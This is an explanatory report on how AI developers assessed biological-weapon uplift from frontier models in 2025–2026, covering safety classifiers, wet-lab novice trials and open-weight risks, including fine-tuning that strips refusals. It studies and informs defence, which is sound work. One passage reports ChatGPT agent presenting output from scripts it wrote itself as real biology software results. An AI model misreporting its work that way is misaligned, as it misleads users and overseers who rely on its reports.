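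| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| VCT | The virologists' average | Above it, as was Sonnet 3.7 |

The first virology task is the only one in the table where a result crossed a threshold meant to indicate dangerous capability. On the questions about weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic also asked the models to design genetic material and get the design past the screening that DNA suppliers use, but no model did both.

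Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic used judgment in applying its lines. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, between the two lines, where the company's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic looked at all the results, decided that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold, and released it under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4. Anthropic also used judgment in deciding about Opus 4. It said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and that its estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model.

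Anthropic was much more confident about the next level, ASL-4, and concluded that Opus 4 was far from it. Experts who tested the model for help with new kinds of weapons thought it unlikely to give other experts substantial uplift, and it scored clearly below the threshold for concern on most of the computational biology tasks.

The new safeguards centered on classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's restrictions, because its experts thought an attacker would need help over a long period rather than one forbidden fact. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights. One limits how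 fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the weights hard to smuggle out because they are such a large file. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's notice, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI moved toward the same position over three months. In April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology, even without safeguards, but that models soon would be able to. On June 18, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3 remained below it. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological*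 (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that he thought the safeguards would have to be nearly perfect.

In its June notice, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless tasks, but was putting safeguards in place without waiting for those studies.

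On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system related to o3 that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described the new model as an incremental improvement on models that were already "on the cusp." OpenAI believed that enough such improvements, even if each looked minor, could take a model over the threshold.

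The outside evaluation supports the word "incremental". Eight people from SecureBio tested a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse harmful requests. They found it performed at "roughly the o3-level" on tasks where searching and combining many sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. They thought searching gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities that a malicious user would value. The agent was also better at pointing someone to the most practical ways of causing harm.

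The clearest numerical gain was on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test that requires expertise few scientists have. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen those ten because they depended mainly on searching the literature and because o3 usually got them wrong. The comparison fairly tested whether better search helped, but not how much better the agent was at biology in general. Ten questions is also a very small sample. If o3 had a 15% chance on each, it would get four or more right by luck in about one attempt in twenty.

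The agent showed no such gain on other tests. SecureBio gave it 15 VCT questions that o3 usually failed, and it failed them too. It did worse than o3 on two unpublished tests in the same style. This is weak evidence, because the agent's behavior seemed to change during testing, when it began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long search. In another task, it could not run biological design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's results. A user without much expertise might have believed that claim.

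OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist on knowledge questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, would still need practical skills and judgment. The model gave some wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

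These reviews are useful but do not measure how much novices gain. The experts estimated what other people could do with the model, and none of the biology tests OpenAI listed for ChatGPT agent compared novices working with and without it. This was typical at the time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers that July, and its *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial only for Anthropic. The comparison presumably left out OpenAI's January 2024 experiment because that experiment tested GPT-4, a much older model.

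On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High, though the evidence of an advance was even thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3, slightly better on some evaluations and slightly worse on others. OpenAI also built a new test that asked three questions about realistic errors in each of 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had personally used. Gpt-5-thinking came first, one percentage point ahead of o3. On an older set of questions about tacit knowledge, o3 was still the best model. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High and that the company was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates.

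OpenAI therefore classed o3 as below High in June and a model of about the same biological ability as High in August. The new label cannot reflect a large jump in danger, because the two models were so similar. More plausibly, o3 was already close to the High threshold, as OpenAI said, and the company had since become less willing to rely on a model being just below it. The safeguards also differed less than the labels suggest, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the later model's safeguards on o3.

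Google reported a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning system it released on August 1. According to the model card, the model had reached the early-warning threshold for CBRN uplift. Google sets that threshold below its danger level to give itself time to respond, so this was not a finding that the model was dangerous either.

### How much a precautionary label should change anyone's mind

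A precautionary classification is some evidence that a model is dangerous, because dangerous models are more likely to get one. The evidence is weaker the more often safe models get one too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is truly over the threshold. The developer's rule flags 95% of dangerous models and, because it is cautious, 50% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and the rule would flag 285 of them. It would also flag 350 of the 700 safe ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

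$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.635} \approx 45\%$$

The observer should raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 45%, which still leaves it more likely safe than not. If the rule flagged only 10% of safe models, it would flag 70 of them alongside the 285 dangerous ones, and the probability would rise to about 80%, though the announcement might read the same in both cases.

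Under the cautious rule, an observer learns more from a decision not to flag a model than from a decision to flag it. The rule leaves 365 models unflagged, of which only 15 are dangerous, so the probability that a model is dangerous falls from 30% to about 4% if it isn't flagged. If Anthropic's tests are anywhere near that sensitive, its clearance of Sonnet 3.7 in February was stronger evidence of safety than its refusal to clear Opus 4 in May was of danger.

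If a company decides to flag its next model whatever the tests find, it flags dangerous and safe models equally often, and the observer should stay at 30%. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4, and OpenAI said it classified GPT-5 largely to prepare for later models. For both models, the test results are better evidence than the label. Opus 4's uplift ratio and virology scores were well above those of earlier Claude models, while GPT-5's results roughly matched o3's.

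The cautious rule is still reasonable. A developer that sees a 45% chance of serious danger has good reason to use its safeguards, and so does one that sees a 10% chance, if the safeguards have few drawbacks and the possible harm is a pandemic. But it is a mistake to confuse the decision to use safeguards with a finding about what the model can do. People make this mistake when they cite ASL-3 as proof that Claude can help build a bioweapon, or cite Anthropic's lack of proof as a reason to think the safeguards were pointless.

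### Self-graded tests, secrecy and publicity

Both companies wrote their own thresholds, chose their own tests and decided what the results meant. Ho and Berg, in a review for the research organization Epoch AI, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision on Opus 4. Part of the problem is that many of the tests had become too easy for the models. Epoch AI found that scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly risen toward the maximum and passed those of human experts. When nearly every new model passes a test, a company can no longer use it to help show that a model is not dangerous.

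Outsiders took part in the evaluations. Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial, and OpenAI published SecureBio's unflattering comparison with o3. This makes it less likely that either company invented or hid results. Each company still had discretion, because the outsiders supplied evidence but did not make the decision.

Uplift scores can shift even with outside grading. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, the commentary *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* put its uplift at about 2.1. Three months later, after Deloitte had updated its rubric, Anthropic gave 1.53 for the same model, so the drop seems to come mostly from the grading. The drop is about as large as the gap between Opus 4's 2.53 and a ratio of 2, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the smaller gap between 2.53 and 2.8.

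Outsiders also cannot check everything. Anthropic keeps some of its CBRN thresholds and results secret, along with details of the attacks it considers most likely, because publishing them could help an attacker. That is a good reason in this field, probably better than in any other area of AI safety. The company shares its complete assessment with its outside testers, but a reader who distrusts the company then has to trust people it selected. A government laboratory with full access and the freedom to publish its own conclusion would answer this objection better, without making the sensitive details public.

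A more cynical objection is that warnings about bioweapons are advertising. A company that says its product may be too dangerous to release without special protection is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. The company may hope the warnings lead to regulation that smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

The usual reply is that the safeguards cost money and turn away some legitimate users. Classifiers use extra computing power on ordinary requests, and Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block harmless work. It set up a process for exempting vetted organizations, which takes effort from both the company and the applicants. OpenAI trained its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions and troubleshooting advice from the general public, although many biologists would find that advice the most useful. It also said it was willing to delay releases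 or switch off features, even if that disappointed users.

These drawbacks are real, but the reply is only moderately strong. Anthropic expected the added computing cost to be "moderate" and the wrongful blocks to affect a narrow range of use, and a company might accept both for good publicity. A developer also has a commercial reason to clear its models, because whenever it fails to clear one, it has to pay for safeguards and annoy its customers. Anthropic released the cheaper Sonnet 4 without the new protections, although the model had scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks. That may have been the right decision, and the planning trial supports it, but it shows where a commercially minded company would be tempted to be lenient.

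Both companies said they wanted to be ready early, and that wish explains the timing better than publicity does. It explains why Anthropic prepared ASL-3 before it had results for Opus 4, and why OpenAI treated a model that performed like o3 as possibly dangerous. A company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish how small the improvement was.

### What the companies concluded about later models

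Neither company went back to the lower level of concern for its most capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. For biology, the *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and the remaining ASL-3 tests as additional. Anthropic had begun to treat ASL-3 as the starting point and to concentrate on ASL-4.

OpenAI continued to classify its leading models as High, applying the label to GPT-5.5 and then, in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, to GPT-Rosalind-5.5. On a private test about experiments in real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, up from 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

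Anthropic has since adopted two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the second concerns novel weapons. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

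## Did AI help novices do the work?

When Anthropic and OpenAI put their strongest biology safeguards on new models in 2025, they published evidence mostly about answers to questions and written plans. The novice claim, that model help lets untrained people succeed at laboratory work, has to be tested in a wet lab. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a wet-lab trial that summer and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It is the largest and longest public trial of its kind. The researchers found no significant benefit from models on their main measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one. In another study, novices who worked only on a computer gained a great deal from models.

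### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They therefore resembled the "novice" in the companies' thresholds.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, the laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions. The group with models could use any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 on the day of its release. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results are better evidence of what models could do than RAND's 2024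 exercise, in which one model often refused to answer.

The five tasks stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Participants first had to measure out small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. The researchers gave participants goals and safety training, but no instructions or other training. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

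The trial's careful design makes its result more trustworthy. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They lowered the passing mark for virus production after the trial because they had supplied too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before learning who was in which group. The funders, which included an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, gave advice but had no authority over the design.

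The researchers blocked chatbots on the study's devices, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

### What the novices managed to do

Almost nobody finished. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio divides the first share by the second:

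$$\text{RR} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio below 1 means that the group with models did worse, but so few participants finished that this is weak evidence of any effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The p-value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, their users would still do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

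The groups differed more on cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (p = 0.025). This comparison deserves less weight than the comparison of all participants. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but people who keep coming for eight weeks may differ from people who give up, and having a model may affect who gives up. Unlike OpenAI in its 2024 experiment, the researchers also tested several tasks without tightening the threshold for significance on each one. Their argument that each task measured a separate skill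 is defensible, but a single significant result is weaker evidence without the stricter threshold.

The most consistent sign of a benefit was in partial progress. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI models was ahead on 21. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly, which counted as success on that task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes this pattern as a positive trend. The results for the steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The researchers allowed for this in their statistical model and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further.

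### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give the study 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it was real. Outside forecasters also expected many more people to finish than did.

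Because so few people finished, the trial had much less power than planned. The researchers afterwards put it at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds of success in the two groups:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here *p₁* is the share of people who succeed with a model and *p₀* is the share who succeed without one. When 6.6% succeed, the odds are about 0.07, or seven successes for every hundred failures. Doubling the odds to 0.14 raises the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%.

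If models really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12%, a trial like this one would miss the improvement almost two times out of three. It would miss a rise to 17% about one time in four.

Someone who had thought it equally likely that models do nothing and that they double the odds would therefore have little reason to move far. A non-significant result turns up about 95% of the time if models do nothing and 64% of the time if they double the odds, so the probability of no effect should rise from 50% to about 60%:

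$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.64} \approx 0.60$$

If the alternative is that models triple the odds, the same result raises the probability of no effect to about 78%. This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant and ignores the researchers' other measurements.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. The analysis uses results from tasks that many people completed to help estimate the effect on tasks that few people completed, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that models multiply the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. The simple count gave 0.79, but it depends on nine finishers,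 while the combined estimate draws on every participant's results.

The combined estimate is probably the best available guess at the size of the benefit. It is weaker evidence that a benefit exists, because the researchers devised the analysis after the fact and its range includes no effect and even a negative one. If the estimate of 1.32 is right, models would raise the share of novices who finish from 6.6% to about 9%, or about two more people in every hundred.

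### The same kind of novice on a screen

Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger benefit in the same month. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The ten people who answered virology questions in the study were part of a group of 57. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and they worked on longer computing problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

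That number seems to be an odds ratio, since the interval given with it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

An odds ratio also allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing Active Site's core tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the participants with model access would have finished, or around 17 of the 77, but only four did. That 23% is above the top of the trial's confidence interval, which corresponds to a completion rate of about 17%. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is fairly good evidence that the gain on on-screen tasks did not fully carry over to the laboratory.

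Zhang's novices also gained nothing from models on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on a computer. Those with models averaged 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The researchers had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read the source rather than search for it. If so, models help partly by finding the right source and putting it to use, and people who already have the source gain less. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

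Even in written work, the benefit depends on the task and the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with a little scientific education wrote attack plans with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. Amazon counted a gain only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so the model may still have helped with biological plans. Anthropic's planning trial had found a clear gain for biology with Claude Opus 4, but the two results do not contradict each other because the studies used different models, participants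 and grading.

### Two smaller pieces of evidence

The only other published laboratory comparison with much detail comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers had begun assessing GPT-4o on laboratory tasks in 2024. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and the other five only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed the whole task, compared with one of the five without it.

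With only ten people, even a difference this big is close to meaningless as a statistic. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the o1 group about one time in four. The results after a second attempt are also unclear. By then, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the others but describes only two successes, one on each attempt.

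The researchers called the study a pilot and said only that its results were consistent with uplift. They also helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what novices can do without such help. Their observations are more useful than the totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. O1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

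In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That finding concerns what models write, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also cites the institute's report, along with work by Anthropic, among earlier hands-on studies that had at most ten participants, were brief, or both.

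| Study | Who took part | What they did | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks, without help | Leading models of mid-2025, no safety classifiers | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees | One three-day laboratory task, with help when stuck | o1 | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt with the model, 1 of 5 without |
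| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computing problems | Leading models of mid-2025 | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with some college science | Written attack plans | Amazon's pre-release evaluation | No confirmed material gain in biology |

The Active Site and Zhang studies are the most useful to compare because their participants used many of the same models. The difference in their results must therefore have more to do with the work than with the models. The users may also have mattered, since some of Zhang's participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

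### Why the help did not carry over

Some of the evidence fits the skeptics' 2024 explanation, that lab work depends on tacit knowledge. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it, or what healthy cells look like under a microscope, which is hard to convey in text.

The results for the separate tasks fit expectations less well. Cell culture relies heavily on trained hands and eyes, and scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. The researchers had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. Assembling DNA starts at a computer, where someone has to compare sequences and choose pieces that will fit together. People with models did no better than the others at completing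 this task, even though a language model ought to be good at the computer work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Sixty people in the group with models had requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 ended up with the right product, so the trouble appeared to have started during the lab work.

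But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That leaves 29 whose approach could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original figures imply.

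Forty-eight of the 60 people failed, and 31 of them had started their final attempt with a plan that could not succeed. The other 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench or ran out of time. Bad plans seem to have stopped more people than bad technique did.

The 41% probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice. People who chose the right pieces despite misleading answers were likely more careful than average, and would have been better in the laboratory too. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how many of the others would have failed anyway. Some of the researchers also work at SecureBio, which created the VCT and so has a stake in whether such tests predict practical help. Still, the notebooks record what people used, which is better evidence than a list of what they requested.

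Novices were badly placed to catch this kind of mistake. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Someone told to use the wrong piece of DNA may work on it for days and may blame their own technique when the experiment fails, whereas they would notice at once if told to press a button that isn't there. In Zhang's study, most novices with models said they tried to check the answers, but they were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

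Novices in the laboratory also found it hard to ask models good questions, because they had to frame the problems themselves, which virologists had already done for the VCT. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although that is an easy way to ask about something one cannot name. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models do. On most of Zhang's question sets, including the VCT, the best model working alone outscored novices who had models to help them.

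People in the trial who used their models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although usage ranged from almost nothing to more than a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

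The completion rate also depends on how the researchers defined success. Participants had to complete all three core tasks to count as finishing. Only 12 of the 77 people with models completed the DNA task, so at most 12 could have finished, however much the models helped with cell culture. A failure at one step can therefore hide real help at the others. This is a fair way to judge whether someone could make a virus, since an attacker also needs every step to work, but it means that better advice on a single difficult step could raise the completion rate suddenly.

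### What each side can claim

The skeptics have the stronger argument about the models of 2025. In the largest test of whether AI helps novices do the work, nearly all participants failed, with or without a model. The trial also supports the complaint that written tests overstate practical danger. Someone who had seen only the VCT or only Zhang's results would have expected the group with models to do far better than it did.

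Skeptics cannot use the trial to show that models give no help. Its main comparison would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, and most of the other measurements lean toward a modest benefit. The trial is also weak evidence that written advice cannot make up for a lack of hands-on skill, because many of the failures began with wrong advice, and later models may give better advice. Although the core tasks were hard, five novices completed them using only the internet.

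Those who warned of the risk can cite the lead at nearly every step and the errors that newer models avoid, but no trial has yet clearly shown that a model helped untrained people do better at a long piece of laboratory work. The burden of proof here is on those who gave the warning, since they made the positive claim.

Neither side should treat the completion rates as an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed, because the trial was easier than an attack in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with suitable materials, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and never had to join the results into one continuous project. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path, and that nobody can easily test the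 risk from beginning to end.

The trial left out some stages, such as obtaining materials, so it provides no evidence on whether, or how much, models help with finding suppliers and equipment. The omission does not bias the comparison between the two groups, since neither had to go through those stages.

In other ways the trial was harder than an attack. Participants could not study outside the sessions, ask anyone for help or continue beyond eight weeks. A determined person could spend a year on the work, learn to use models well and connect them to specialized biological software. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case.

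The most obvious change is in the models. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the evidence that the newer ones would help more is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including unclear images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer to real laboratory work than polished questions are, but the test doesn't involve novices.

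A repeat of Active Site's trial would have to address its low statistical power. If 6.6% of the internet group finished again, the trial would need about 440 people per group, by the standard formula, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. That is nearly six times as many as Active Site had. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that studies of this kind should aim for statistical significance at all. They recommend splitting the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and recording where and why people get stuck. In Active Site's trial, people who could not keep cells alive never got to try producing a virus, so nobody knows whether a model would have helped them do it.

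## What did the findings show about open-weight models?

Most of the 2025 evidence concerns closed models, which run on their developers' computers. It does not directly apply to open-weight models, which the most heated arguments of 2024 were about. An open-weight model may contain as much virology knowledge as a closed one, but Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's High safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model.

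### What changes when anyone can download the model

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers that protect a closed model. The main protection left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which the holder of the weights can undo by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). Researchers have tried to make open models resist such fine-tuning, but according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections.

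Few people have the equipment and skill to modify the largest models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore describes the risk as concentrated among well-resourced actors, but adds that a modified copy can spread to many other users. These users would still need powerful hardware to run the copy, but they wouldn't have to fine-tune it themselves.

Open models refuse fewer dangerous biology requests than closed ones, even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous requests, while the best open model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI later ran the same test on 13 open models and got higher figures for three of them, with a top score of 77.1%.

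The developer of a closed model can also correct a mistake after release, whereas open models come with "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). While SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added new refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30%.

Closed models are not perfectly secure either, since people find jailbreaks for them. Some of the 2025 findings do apply to open models. Active Site ran its laboratory trial without safety classifiers, so in that respect its novices worked as they would have with an open model. The trial found no clear benefit, and that result is relevant to open models of similar ability.

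### OpenAI's worst-case test

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. Before the release, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the larger model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would not use that version.

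OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify gpt-oss but not build a model like it from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it to use a web browser and to do as well as possible on biology questions. They compared the result with existing open models and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

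| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors inserted into published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in procedures that scientists had used themselves | Lower | Significantly higher |
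| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more advanced than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give them all the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This supports the conclusion that the release added little. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Like the other written tests of 2025, theirs involved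 no laboratory work.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model no better than o3 should be below High too. But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even though it was similar to o3. OpenAI could reply that this was a precaution, and that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the company's own tests. Still, a company that is cautious about borderline models has more reason to be cautious about an open-weight one, because it can't withdraw the weights after release.

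Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI for relying on its own framework without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests, but OpenAI made the decision. The same article notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's study improved on counting refusals, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open model.

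### How long a closed-model lead lasts

Safeguards on a closed model are most useful while no open model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how long that period lasts, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. An earlier analysis had found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

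On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, which outscored 94% of the virologists on the VCT. With a lag of three to six months, an open model of the same general ability would be released between mid-July and mid-October. Epoch AI's scores for individual models roughly fit this. A version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 released on July 25 scored 145.8, against 147.3 for o3, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, scored 148.2.

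The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

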